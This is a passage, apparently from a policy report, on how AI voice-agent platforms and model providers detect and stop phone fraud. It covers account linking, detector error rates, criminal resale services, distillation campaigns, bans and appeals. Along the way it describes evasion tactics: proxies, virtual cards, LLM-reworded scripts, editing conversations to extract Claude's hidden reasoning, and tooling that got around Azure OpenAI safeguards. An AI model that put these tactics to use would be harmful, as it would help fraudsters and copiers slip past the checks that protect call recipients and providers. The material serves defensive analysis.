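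AWS's *Data retention* says that Fable 5.2 also requires human review and that AWS doesn't share the content with Anthropic. The arrangement was different in June, when InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that customers had to let Anthropic keep their prompts and the model's answers.

These rules depend on how powerful the model is, which is a poor guide to the risk of phone fraud. AWS doesn't retain traffic to Claude Opus 4.8, and the University of Illinois scam agents were able to carry out scams using GPT-4o in 2024. A fraudulent operator doesn't need a model whose traffic AWS stores for review, so for voice fraud the agent platform's own transcripts matter more than the cloud company's logs.

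### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose 20 of a platform's 10,000 customers (0.2%) are abusive, and its transcript detector catches 90% of abusers and wrongly flags 2% of honest customers. Nobody knows the true share of abusers, but 0.2% is the share of customers that Telnyx says ever face a traceback.

The detector flags 18 of the 20 abusers and 2% of the 9,980 honest firms, which is about 200. Only 18 of the 218 flagged firms, or about 8%, are abusers. If the platform closed every flagged account, it would cut off about 11 honest firms for each abuser.

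A second signal can help a great deal. Suppose the platform also checks whether each customer does the kind of business it claims to do, and this check flags 70% of abusers and 5% of honest firms. The table shows what happens if the platform acts only on customers that both signals flag.

| Signals required | Abusers flagged | Honest firms flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
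| Transcript detector alone | 18 | 200 | 8% |
| Both, with independent errors | 13 | 10 | 56% |
| Both, if half of the 200 honest firms also fail the second check | 13 | 100 | 11% |

The calculation is simplest with odds. Before any check, the odds that a customer is abusive are 1 to 499. Each independent signal multiplies those odds by the rate at which it flags abusers divided by the rate at which it flags honest firms:

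**(1 ÷ 499) × (0.90 ÷ 0.02) × (0.70 ÷ 0.05) ≈ 1.26**

Odds of 1.26 to 1 are a probability of about 56%.

The last row of the table shows why the two signals need different evidence. A credit union's agent talks about suspicious card payments all day, so it might trigger a transcript detector. If it did, it would probably also trigger a detector that searches its instructions for the same words. Company records, payment details or complaints from people the agent called would be better second signals, because an honest credit union has no particular reason to fail those checks.

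Requiring both signals also misses more abusers, seven instead of two. A platform can avoid this by using the second signal only to decide which cases to review first. If each review takes 20 minutes, staff could review the 23 customers that both signals flag in under eight hours. Reviewing all 218 would take about 73 hours, and the platform could keep the remaining 195 on a low call limit until staff reviewed them.

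A detector that scores each call can also raise false alarms about honest customers who make many calls. If it wrongly flags one call in 1,000, the boiler firm's 2,000 reminder calls have about an 86% chance of producing at least one false alarm. The platform should therefore look at the share of an account's calls that the detector flags, which would be around 0.1% for the boiler firm and probably far higher for a fraudster who uses the same script all day.

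This works less well if the detector misclassifies something in the firm's script, because it may repeat the error on every call. More context can correct such errors. Anthropic found that its classifier for nuclear weapons had flagged harmless discussions of current events, and that the layered summaries, which combined several flagged conversations, identified them correctly.

### Recording law and confidential calls

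To review transcripts, a platform needs the right to make and keep them. US federal law allows recording a call if one participant consents, but California and roughly a dozen other states generally require everyone's consent. A company that analyzes calls live can be sued even if it isn't on the call. In *Ambriz v. Google* (2025), callers sued Google over an AI service that companies such as Verizon used on their customer calls. A federal judge in California held that Google's ability to use the calls for its own purposes was enough for the case to proceed.

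A platform can reduce this risk by having every agent announce that the call is recorded and checked for fraud. The announcement probably wouldn't make a fake bank call less convincing, since real banks say much the same thing.

Calls can also contain medical details, legal advice or trade secrets that the operator has promised to protect. The Illinois ARDC, which regulates lawyers in the state, considers zero data retention generally more appropriate for sensitive information. It warns that AI companies may still keep separate logs to detect abuse, often for 30 days, and that people may read them.

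#### What zero data retention removes

By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, including for its speech and live voice services. Approved customers can keep their content out of the logs, but are then responsible for making sure their own users follow OpenAI's rules. Under similar agreements, Anthropic keeps its classifiers' results even when it deletes the conversations, so it could know that an account had set off 400 fraud warnings in a week without being able to read the calls.

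Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has required customers of its most powerful models to let it store their conversations for 30 days, even if they otherwise have zero data retention. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that software can detect some misuse, such as an extortion campaign, only by comparing many requests. By default, employees can't read the stored conversations. A few approved reviewers can open them in cases such as an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do.

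Many customers in regulated industries found this hard to accept, according to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. The plan it describes, announced in September, lets customers keep the data in their own cloud storage while Anthropic's software scans it for patterns. Anthropic said it would phase the plan in from autumn 2026. In the meantime, eligible customers on Bedrock have zero data retention until 31 December 2026.

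OpenAI had announced a similar system two weeks earlier, which its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) calls Private Safety Processing. Anthropic's system sends flags directly to the customer, whose own staff investigate. In OpenAI's system, OpenAI also receives a limited signal with the type and severity of the suspected misuse but none of the content.

Anthropic's arrangement suits a bank that wants to catch a dishonest employee or someone using a stolen password. It would also work for an agent platform, which could investigate the operator whose activity was flagged. But if the customer receiving the flag were the fraudster, they would only learn to be more careful. Anthropic limits the plan to eligible organisations, so a company like Harrow Vale would have trouble qualifying.

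OpenAI can act against a dishonest customer without the customer's cooperation, but with little evidence. From a signal of severe suspected fraud alone, it can't tell a bank's fraud department from somebody imitating one. A customer can choose to share its conversations when it appeals, but an honest bank might be unable to because of its duties to its own clients. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by OpenAI engineer Tetali, includes appeals among the challenges that such systems still face.

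### Whether to exempt large customers from review

Large customers have the strongest case for not having the platform's staff read their calls. The platform knows who they are and can sue them, and many of them already employ people to monitor misuse. They are also probably less likely to be fraudsters, which makes flags against them even less reliable. If only 1 in 10,000 large customers were abusive, the same transcript detector would flag about 200 honest firms and at most one abuser for every 10,000 customers screened, and staff would read confidential calls from all the flagged firms.

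But a large customer can do more damage when something goes wrong. A thief who steals its password also gets its high call limits, and Anthropic says stolen business credentials are difficult to detect without monitoring traffic. A large customer may also be a reseller with a fraudulent client, or a real business that breaks calling laws.

A customer's size is also a poor measure of its need for privacy. A small clinic has the same duty to protect its patients' privacy as a hospital chain, but less bargaining power. If platforms exempt only their biggest customers from monitoring, the clinic has to promise its patients less privacy or find another supplier.

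According to Microsoft, customers with a dedicated account relationship can apply to end the storage and human review of their conversations, but automated checks may continue as the text passes through. If those checks find signs of severe or repeated abuse, Microsoft can limit the customer's access or ask the customer to accept human review again. Microsoft admits that detection may be less accurate without human reviewers.

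An agent platform could do the same for hospitals and banks, while still checking their call volumes, complaints and use of tools. It shouldn't extend the exemption to resellers unless they identify the client behind each call, because a platform can know a reseller well and still know little about the reseller's clients.

The platform also needs a way to end the exemption when it suspects abuse. OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero data retention from a customer for particular models if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks, but it notifies the customer in writing first. A hospital would need that notice to protect its patients' records, but the notice could also let a fraudster move calls elsewhere before OpenAI stored any of them.

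## One operator behind many accounts, and many users behind one

Identity checks, call limits and transcript detectors mostly apply to one account at a time. An operator can get around them by opening twenty accounts, and a reseller can make them nearly useless by putting thirty businesses on one account. Platforms therefore need to know which accounts are run by the same operator and how many businesses use each account.

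### How a platform links accounts

Suppose the ring behind Harrow Vale wants more than the one line it is allowed. It pays 20 students, opens 20 accounts under 20 company names, and runs one line on each. Each account looks small and has a different passport on file, but the same few people run all of them, which is usually detectable.

| What the accounts share | Innocent explanation | How a careful operator avoids it |
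|---|---|---|
| Payment card | One owner with two businesses, or an agency paying for its clients | A new virtual card for each account |
| Device, recognised by details such as browser settings and fonts | A shared office computer | Software that imitates a different device for each account |
| Network address | An office, a mobile network or a privacy service | Residential proxies, which send traffic through home internet connections |
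| Timing | Normal business hours | Random delays |
| Near-identical instructions | The platform's own template | A language model that rewords each copy |

A single match is weak evidence because there are so many pairs of accounts to compare. A platform with 10,000 customers has about 50 million pairs, and a ring of 20 accounts makes up only 190 of them. If one unrelated pair in 1,000 has near-identical instructions, matching on instructions would produce about 50,000 false links. Unrelated customers rarely share a payment card, but even one pair in a million would produce about 50 false links. Requiring both matches would leave fewer than one false link, as long as the coincidences are independent. If the ring used the same instructions for all 20 accounts but one card for only 14, this rule would find the 14 and miss the other six.

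The coincidences aren't independent when an agency manages the accounts. The agency may pay for all its clients with one card and give them the same script, so the rule would link thirty honest boiler firms as strongly as it links the ring.

Software can compare two scripts by breaking each into overlapping runs of five words, then dividing the number of runs they share by the total number of different runs. A 104-word script has 100 such runs. Changing two words that are far apart can alter ten of them, so the original and the copy share 90 runs out of 110, or 82%. A language model could reword the script enough to bring the overlap close to zero. Comparing meanings instead of words would still catch the copy, but it would also match scripts from honest firms that send boiler reminders.

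Timing is harder to disguise if the ring wants to use all its accounts efficiently. One sign is that one account starts calling whenever another stops. A platform can test whether this is a coincidence by shuffling the days in one account's record many times and counting how often the shuffled record fits the other account's as well as the real one does. Shuffling whole days preserves business hours, so two firms don't look linked just because both close at five.

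Social networks have used timing this way for years. SynchroTrap, described by Cao, Yang and colleagues in 2014, looked for Facebook and Instagram accounts that repeatedly did the same things at about the same time. It uncovered more than two million malicious accounts in a month. Phone fraud is harder to detect this way, because a ring's accounts can all call different people.

Once the platform has the links, it can group connected accounts, but long chains can join unrelated customers. If a fraudster shares an internet address with an agency, and the agency shares a card with thirty clients, software that accepts any chain of links would put them all in one group. Requiring each account to match several others in the group avoids most such mistakes, but it misses accounts with few links to the group.

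### The accounts used to copy Claude

The most detailed public example of account linking comes from Anthropic, a model provider. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), it accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission. *Distillation* means training one AI model on the answers of a stronger one, and companies often do it with their own models to make cheaper versions. Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to the three companies.

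That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which wouldn't be unusual for a software developer. The requests looked ordinary too. A typical one asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. The campaigns stood out because variations of such requests arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all targeting the same narrow skill.

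Anthropic linked the accounts through internet addresses, technical details attached to the requests, and servers. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and synchronised their activity, apparently to spread the load. Moonshot used several types of account, which made its campaign harder to recognise as one operation, but some details in the requests matched the public profiles of its senior staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, nearly half of MiniMax's traffic moved to it within 24 hours.

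Anthropic needed some of this evidence only to name the company responsible. A voice platform could often stop investigating earlier. To apply one call limit to the ring's 20 accounts, it would need to show that the accounts are linked, but not identify the leader.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes further campaigns by seven Chinese labs. Alibaba ran the largest, with over 151 million exchanges between May and July. The four campaigns below show how thinly an operator can spread its traffic across accounts. The last column is an average, so individual accounts may have been much busier.

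| Company | Accounts | Exchanges | Period | Exchanges per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | More than 3,500 | Nearly 3 million | 1 day | About 860 |
| Zhipu | 273 | 770,609 | 10 days | About 280 |
| Xiaomi | More than 1,500 | More than 400,000 | 20 days | About 13 |
| Moonshot | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 | 10 days | About 6 |

A limit of 100 exchanges a day per account would have cut most of Alibaba's peak traffic. The average Moonshot account would have stayed far below that limit, so only a limit on the whole group of accounts would have reduced Moonshot's traffic.

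Outsiders can't easily check these attributions because the logs are private, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. The US NSA, CISA and FBI reached similar conclusions about most of the same companies in a joint September 2026 advisory, although they may have relied partly on the same evidence. The agencies advise AI companies to look for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and for subscriptions with far more use than one person could generate.

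#### What happened after the accounts were linked

Alibaba's first pool had nearly 5,000 accounts, with residential proxies, disposable email addresses and virtual cards. Anthropic banned the pool, but Alibaba quickly switched to a second one. Some of Alibaba's accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so a group of linked accounts may belong to a supplier with several customers rather than to one operator.

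These suppliers are proxy services, known as "transfer stations", that resell access to models in places where the providers don't offer it. In February, Anthropic described one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed copying with unrelated customers' requests. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026) describes a Beijing office building where about six tenants sell access to Claude and ChatGPT. Such resellers advertise openly on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site, and take payment in yuan.

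Identity checks raise intermediaries' costs but don't stop them. According to Lawfare, intermediaries generate fake IDs and, if those fail, send recruiters to low-income countries to find real people who can pass the checks in person. These recruits play the same role as the student at Harrow Vale, but as part of an organised business.

Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation and ban them together. It can also require proof of identity when it sees signs of resale. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) reports that by October the company had banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of their first attempt. Accounts that keep trying to extract Claude's reasoning get tighter limits, and since 24 September they have had to pay for requests that Anthropic's most accurate filters block.

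Anthropic also made new accounts less useful for copying. Its *Preserved thinking* explains that Claude returns its reasoning in encrypted form, but that copiers could trick it into revealing the text by editing the earlier part of a conversation. On several models, accounts created since 31 August cannot make such edits, and on the newest models no account can. On some models, only the account that produced the encrypted reasoning and accounts linked to it can reuse that reasoning, so a banned copier can't simply carry on from a new account. The customer makes these links, since accounts it has placed under the same parent organisation automatically count as linked.

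Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives an early estimate that the new methods reduced the data that copiers could harvest by around 90% to 99%. This estimate measures how much reasoning the copiers got, not how many fraudulent accounts remained open. A voice platform couldn't adopt the most distinctive part of this defence, which is to withhold something hidden that the copiers want. A phone fraudster wants the call itself, which is also what every honest customer pays for.

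#### A network of dating apps

One case in Anthropic's September report is closer to phone fraud. An app studio in China ran more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human, but Claude played the users' matches. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 AI characters talked with at least 25,000 people and produced about 2.36 million messages. The studio also paid real people to make video calls, so that suspicious users would see a human face.

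No single conversation exposed the scheme, because the instructions read like ordinary role-play and didn't mention how the apps made money. The studio also gave parts of the code different names in each app so that app stores wouldn't recognise the apps as copies. It used Claude through throwaway accounts, most of them connected to Chinese proxy networks. Anthropic says its broader checks for abusive accounts often shut such accounts down. An operator can easily reword its instructions, but it may have to buy its accounts and internet connections from the same suppliers as everyone else.

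### When one account serves many users

Many resellers are ordinary marketing agencies. Some put their own name and logo on a platform's product, a practice called *white-labelling*, so a client may not know which platform its agent runs on. An agency can keep all its clients in one account or give each client a sub-account. Sub-accounts let the platform tell the clients' calls apart, though it may have to rely on the agency to identify the clients.

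Putting many clients in one account can hide a fraudulent one. Suppose an agency has 30 clients that each make 100 calls a day, and one of them is a fraud. The platform's detector flags 60% of the fraudulent client's calls and 0.1% of the honest clients' calls. The fraudulent client would stand out in its own account, but in the shared account the detector would flag about 63 of 3,000 calls, or 2.1%. A platform that reviewed only accounts with at least 5% of their calls flagged would miss it.

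A platform can sometimes find the separate users without the reseller's help by grouping the traffic within an account. An account that serves one business usually has one company name, a few scripts and a steady schedule. Thirty company names in four languages suggest resale, which may break the contract even if every client is honest.

Anthropic found an account shared by more than a dozen unrelated customers while investigating possible misuse in biology. Someone had created it with a randomly generated email address and ran it through US servers that hid the user's location. The customers exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days, and one of them drafted a full grant application for research on pox viruses in about an hour. The people running the account logged in through proxies that a banned group of accounts had also used. Shared proxies can link many accounts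 to one operator, and here they also helped to explain why one account had so many users.

A reseller can have reasons to hide who is involved. According to Anthropic, MiniMax set up a proxy service through a shell company with no obvious connection to MiniMax. The service sells only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own, and Anthropic infers that it exists to collect conversations for training. A check of the reseller's registration would show an independent company.

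The users also may not know whose model they are using. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days and passed off the answers as coming from its Kimi model. A flow-down clause, which requires a customer to pass the provider's rules on to its users, means little to users who don't know the provider is involved.

### Services built for criminals

#### p1bot

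Some resellers exist to serve criminals. One of them, p1bot, is built for "press 1" scams, in which a recorded message warns people about a problem with their bank account and asks them to press 1, which connects them to a scammer. p1bot lets the scammer handle the rest of the call without speaking. A subscriber registers through the messaging app Telegram, pays $399 a month in cryptocurrency, and gets a phone that runs in a web browser. The phone can show a false number, play AI-generated clips that sound like a bank's phone menu, and record the keys the victim presses.

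Help Net Security reports that researchers at Mirage Security worked this out from p1bot's web code, which its developers had left readable. They didn't need to open an account or place a call. The code contained a fixed list of 23 ElevenLabs voices, 15 English, four French and four Spanish. Subscribers could use these through p1bot's accounts or add voices from their own ElevenLabs accounts.

Scammers who subscribed to p1bot used its ElevenLabs account, so ElevenLabs had no direct relationship with them. The text wouldn't have proved misuse, since "press 1 to speak to our fraud team" is a normal line for a bank. The fixed list of 23 voices might have been more useful, because an honest company usually needs only one or two for its phone menu, and few unrelated customers would choose the same 23. Once ElevenLabs had the list, it could search for every account that used most of those voices,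 though the search would miss a subscriber who brought only one voice of their own.

Mirage's chief executive, Ross Lazerowitz, says ElevenLabs responded quickly, investigated the accounts and took action, helped by its tracing features. ElevenLabs declined to comment. It is unclear how long p1bot had been using the service, how many accounts were involved, or whether ElevenLabs had already noticed any of them. The case is good evidence that a voice provider can act on an outside report, but weaker evidence of how well its own monitoring works.

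#### ATHR

A newer service automates the conversation as well. Abnormal AI's *AI Meets Voice Phishing* (2026) describes ATHR, which criminals can buy for $4,000 plus 10% of their profits. The victim gets an email, apparently from a company such as Google or Coinbase, that warns of a locked account and gives a number to call. An AI agent answers and follows a ten-part script. It describes suspicious activity on the account, pretends to start a recovery process, and asks for a six-digit code. The buyer can meanwhile steer the victim through a fake login page, which the service offers for eight brands.

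Limits on outbound calling wouldn't affect ATHR because the victims place the calls. Letting new operators only answer calls would barely reduce this kind of fraud, even though it seems a cautious first stage. A platform would have to check what the agent says to callers, and perhaps ask them how they got the number.

ATHR's settings page labels its voices "ATHR TTS" and lists a model called Sonic 3. The speech company Cartesia sells a model of the same name, so ATHR may be reselling a commercial voice under its own brand, as p1bot did more openly. The name alone doesn't prove that, and Abnormal AI doesn't identify a supplier. An outside supplier, if there is one, may see only a customer that sends text and receives audio.

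The seller's 10% share gives it a reason to track what buyers earn. ATHR logs the time, campaign and agent for every call, with tabs for a recording and transcript. Investigators could use those records to see which buyer ran which calls, even though the voice supplier knew only ATHR.

#### An influence service for hire

Political manipulation has a similar business model. In April 2025 Anthropic reported that it had banned a commercial service that ran influence campaigns for clients in several countries. The service used Claude to manage more than 100 fake personas on Facebook and X, and to decide when each should comment on, like or share a post. The personas interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, though none of their posts went viral.

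This operator posed both problems. It was behind more than 100 accounts on social networks, and it was a single Anthropic customer working for at least four clients with different political aims. The mixture of aims may have made its traffic harder to recognise as propaganda, since no single cause ran through it, but a customer writing for opposing or unrelated causes in several countries is reason enough to ask who it works for.

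### Stolen access and the Storm-2139 case

A criminal can avoid opening an account by stealing access to someone else's. Programs usually log in to an AI service with an *API key*, a long secret code. Developers sometimes leave these keys in public code or inside an app, where anyone who finds one can use the service at the owner's expense.

Microsoft sued a group it calls Storm-2139 for reselling access to its Azure OpenAI service. According to Microsoft, the group collected customers' exposed keys, built software that got around the safeguards, and resold access with instructions for making harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities. Microsoft divided the group into people who built the tools, people who supplied them to others, and people who used them. The users therefore got access through a reseller that wasn't a Microsoft customer.

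Microsoft filed the case in a federal court in Virginia in December 2024, at first against unnamed defendants. The court allowed it to seize a website central to the operation. Members of the operation then began guessing at each other's identities online, and some wrote to Microsoft to blame others. In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. The seizure seems to have been more effective than any contract could have been, because the people it affected had never agreed to a contract.

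Criminals can now search for keys on a large scale. Anthropic describes one criminal who used ten rented servers to download 1.8 million Android apps and scan them for secrets. In related attacks, a thief used a stolen AI key against further targets for about three weeks.

In three weeks on a voice platform, a thief using 30 lines for three-minute calls could place about 300,000 calls on the boiler firm's account. If the platform had limited the firm to 20 calls a day, more than double what it needs, the thief could place only 420. The platform could also apply its grouping software within the account, where the thief's calls would probably form a second group with a new script, a new network address and different hours. It could then cancel the stolen key and leave the firm's own agent running.

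### How telephone rules deal with resale

Telephone companies have resold each other's services for decades. If Harrow Vale buys calling from a small reseller, which hands its traffic to a wholesale carrier, the carrier has no contract with Harrow Vale and may never learn its name. US rules therefore separately require the carrier to know its *upstream provider*, the company that hands it the calls.

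The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026) sets out the current rule. A provider must take "reasonable and effective steps" to ensure that the companies sending it traffic directly aren't using it to bring a "high volume of illegal traffic" onto the US network. It must also describe those steps in its filing in the Robocall Mitigation Database, the FCC's public list of providers and their precautions. The duty covers only direct senders, so the carrier has to check the reseller, and the reseller has to check Harrow Vale.

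This duty is looser than a provider's duty to prevent its own customers from placing illegal calls. A carrier could argue that it complied even though a reseller sent it some fraudulent calls, provided the volume was low. Neither rule specifies which steps are enough.

In May 2026 the FCC proposed replacing the general wording with specific requirements. It also wants stronger oversight by the body that governs call signing. That body sets the terms on which providers get the digital certificates they need to sign calls. The certificates expire, so a provider that lost its authorisation would soon be unable to sign calls.

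The proposal would also require the provider that serves the caller directly to grade how confidently it can vouch for the number. Providers can already pay another company to do the technical work of signing, but they have to choose the grade themselves and use their own certificate. The requirement is meant to keep the judgement with the company that knows the customer, but that company may be the small reseller with the strongest reason to give high grades.

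The FCC's $4.5 million case against Voxbeam depends on a simpler test of whether the foreign provider that sent it calls was in the database. Nobody has to decide how much Voxbeam should have known about the calls, because it could have looked up the provider's name. A requirement to check a list is much easier to enforce than a duty to take reasonable steps, but a dishonest reseller that has filed its paperwork will pass the check.

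#### Who gets the phone numbers

Phone numbers pass through resellers too. A provider can get them directly from the national administrator or indirectly from another provider, as an agent platform does when it rents numbers from Twilio and lends them to operators. Carriers have to report numbers they have passed to another company separately from those their own customers use, but these reports don't include the name of the person who ultimately calls from each number.

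Since 2023 the FCC has required internet-based telephone companies that want direct access to phone numbers to make promises about robocalls and disclose their owners. That year it also asked whether companies with direct access should have to collect the same promises from any provider they pass numbers to. The rules it adopted in November 2026 add national security certifications for direct access. Tighter conditions on direct access may make buying numbers from a reseller more attractive, unless resellers have to meet them too.

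### Whether agent platforms could police their resellers

An agent platform could impose a similar duty by contract. The marketing agency would register as a reseller, check each boiler firm's identity and business, and attach a client code to every call. The platform would apply its limits and detectors to each code instead of to the whole account. If somebody complained about a call, the agency would have 24 hours to say which client placed it, the same deadline telephone companies have for tracing calls.

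Agencies might object that the platform could use a client list to sell to their clients directly. Using codes in place of names mostly solves this, because the platform needs the name behind a code only when something goes wrong. Small agencies would more reasonably object to the cost of checking clients that pay them very little. The platform could reduce that cost by doing the identity checks itself, as 365 Agents does when it requires each client's own representative to pass one.

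Someone also has to check that the agency is telling the truth. The platform could choose ten of the thirty clients at random and ask for their records. If six of the thirty were fake, the sample would include at least one of them about 93% of the time. If only one were fake, the chance would be one in three. An audit is therefore better at exposing a dishonest agency than at finding an honest agency's one bad client.

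The platform can also check the codes against the traffic. A dishonest agency might put several clients under one code, or split one fraudster across ten codes to get ten times the limit. The platform would then see traffic from several businesses under one code, or from one business under several codes. The software for linking accounts would look for the same patterns.

None of this applies to a reseller that doesn't disclose that it is one. p1bot would have opened its account as an ordinary customer, and a platform could catch it only through its traffic or an outside report. A registration duty would still help, because honest agencies could declare their clients and the platform could treat undeclared resale as a stronger warning sign.

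It is less clear who would check the platform. It earns money on every minute a reseller's clients use, so it has a reason not to examine those clients closely. 许 reports that Anthropic said it lost "meaningful" revenue by refusing business from copiers, whose traffic ran to trillions of tokens. The model provider could audit the platform, but it has the same conflict of interest, and the platform could move to a less demanding provider. The FCC can order every other company in the telephone network to stop taking a provider's calls, but no regulator has that kind of power over AI models.

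For calls to US numbers, the FCC's existing rules may already require a platform to know the reseller whose calls it takes, if the FCC's July argument that dialling platforms count as voice providers holds and the reseller also counts as one. The platform would then have to describe its checks in the database, and the FCC could remove it from the database for failing to carry them out. A reseller that only writes scripts and sends invoices would probably not count as a voice provider, and the platform would then have to treat the boiler firms as its own customers.

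## Suspending operators, warning others, and where abusers go next

When a platform suspects an operator of abuse, it has to decide how sure it needs to be before acting. An agent can place hundreds of calls an hour, so waiting for certainty harms the people it calls, but acting on every flag would cut off many honest firms.

### From the first flag to the appeal

Suppose Harrow Vale has behaved well for months and now has 20 lines. At 6 p.m. on a Friday, the ring drops the boiler script and starts impersonating a bank. At three minutes a call, the 20 lines handle 400 calls an hour. The platform's detector flags the account after 15 minutes. No law sets a timetable for what comes next, but this one would be workable.

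| Step | Who decides | Time after the flag |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the account to one line and preserve its records | Software | One minute |
| Ask the operator to explain | A fraud reviewer | 15 minutes |
| Suspend the account | The same reviewer, without needing approval | One hour |
| Tell the voice provider and the telephone company | The reviewer | Two hours |
| Report to the police and the impersonated bank | Fraud or legal staff | The same day |
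| Hear an appeal | Somebody who didn't make the decision | One working day |

Software can make the first cut to an account's phone lines because the platform can easily undo it. If no reviewer is on duty until nine on Monday morning, an account with 20 lines could place about 25,000 calls over the weekend, while an account with one line could place about 1,250. An honest firm flagged by mistake could place fewer calls that weekend, but its phone line would still work.

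The platform should preserve an operator's records, including earlier versions of the script, recordings, payment details and login addresses, before questioning the operator, because a fraudster who is questioned may delete the agent. US authorities can require a communications provider to keep records for 90 days while they seek a court order, but only once they know there is something to ask for. Until then, the platform's own deletion schedule applies.

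Asking the operator for an explanation makes sense if there could be an innocent one, for example if a bank has hired the operator as its call centre. If the agent is already collecting security codes for a heating company, the reviewer can suspend the operator without asking.

The platform also knows which people read out a code. If it sends the bank their phone numbers that evening, the bank may be able to freeze their accounts before the money leaves. Handing transcripts to the police can take longer, since US law limits what communications companies may give the government without a legal demand, except in emergencies. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 146 government requests for content, 620 for other data and 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026.

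Appeals are usually the slowest step. According to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, a banned user logs in and fills out a form, and its Safeguards team can investigate further. Anthropic promises to reply as soon as it can but gives no deadline. A pharmacy whose agent answers its phone needs a decision within hours, though someone who has lost access to a chatbot may be able to wait longer.

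### How often bans are mistaken

Anthropic has published the number of accounts it bans, the appeals it gets and the bans it reverses since Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025).

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | about 1,000 | 2.9% |
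| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

In the latest period, bans rose almost eightfold and the success rate of appeals tripled. Anthropic doesn't explain either change. It may have made more mistakes as it banned more accounts, or its reviewers may have become more lenient. The figures don't separate businesses from chatbot users, or fraud from other grounds for a ban, such as opening an account in a country Anthropic doesn't serve.

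The reversal rate is a poor measure of how many bans were wrong, because only about 3.5% of banned users appealed. If everyone who didn't appeal deserved their ban, Anthropic wrongly banned 42,000 accounts, or 0.37% of the total. If they were innocent as often as those who appealed, it wrongly banned about 1.2 million. The true figure is probably nearer the low end, since people with throwaway accounts have little reason to appeal, but some honest users give up too. Reviewers can also uphold a wrongful ban or reverse a deserved one.

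The false positive rate is the share of honest customers that a company bans, so to calculate it Anthropic would have to estimate how many honest customers it has as well as count its wrongful bans. A better test of the bans themselves would be to have outsiders re-examine a random sample, including bans that nobody appealed. If they reviewed 400 bans and found that about 5% were wrong, that estimate would be accurate to within about two percentage points.

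Comparisons with other companies are difficult. The European Commission reports that online platforms in the EU reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed, but these include decisions about single posts. OpenAI's EU report for 2024 covers ChatGPT accounts closed over content, so it is a poor guide to how the company treats businesses that build agents. ElevenLabs bans customers for serious or persistent violations but doesn't appear to publish how many. An honest business therefore can't find out which voice platform is least likely to suspend it by mistake.

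### Why companies rarely warn each other

After the ban, the ring still has its company, its script and the student's passport. If it moved to four more platforms and each took 17 hours to catch it while it ran 20 lines, it could place another 27,200 calls. A warning from the first platform could prevent most of them, as outside researchers' report on p1bot led ElevenLabs to act. Fraudsters also use several kinds of service at once, and a ban from one doesn't close their accounts on the others. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) describes users banned by OpenAI who had combined ChatGPT with social media accounts to pose as a dating agency, law firms and US officials.

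Companies have legal reasons not to warn others, because a warning that names the student contains personal data. Data protection law in the EU and the UK accepts fraud prevention as a reason to share such data, but the platform may share only what is necessary, and the student can usually ask to see it and object.

If the platform calls an honest firm a fraud, the firm could sue for defamation. Courts often protect warnings given in good faith to someone with a legitimate interest in them, but the platform might have to go to court to get that protection. The platform would be safer stating what it can prove, for example that it closed the account after the customer's AI agent introduced itself as a bank on 100 calls.

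Under competition law, competitors that agree to refuse a particular customer risk being accused of a boycott, but they can share facts about the customer and decide separately. In *Cement Manufacturers Protective Association v. United States* (1925), the Supreme Court allowed cement makers to exchange information about customers to protect themselves from fraud.

A platform could avoid many of these problems by sharing the script, the web links and the phone numbers the agent called from, without naming the operator. Other platforms could then search their own accounts for matches. A match should lead to a review rather than an automatic ban, or one platform's mistake would shut an honest firm out of the others too.

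AI companies have a channel for sharing warnings, but it wasn't designed for phone fraud. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, signed an agreement to share information about threats to their models, flaws in them and dangerous capabilities. The forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* names six participants: Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. None is a specialist voice-agent platform, and a fake bank call doesn't clearly fit any of the three categories. The forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have shared security flaws and jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards). The forum plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other developers of advanced models.

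In April 2026, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the forum to detect Chinese competitors copying their models (Ghaffary and Eastland, 2026). Rivals can evidently share evidence about customers who break their terms. But the AI companies have less reason to do this for phone fraud, because it mostly costs other people money, while copying costs the companies money directly.

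### What banks' reports achieve

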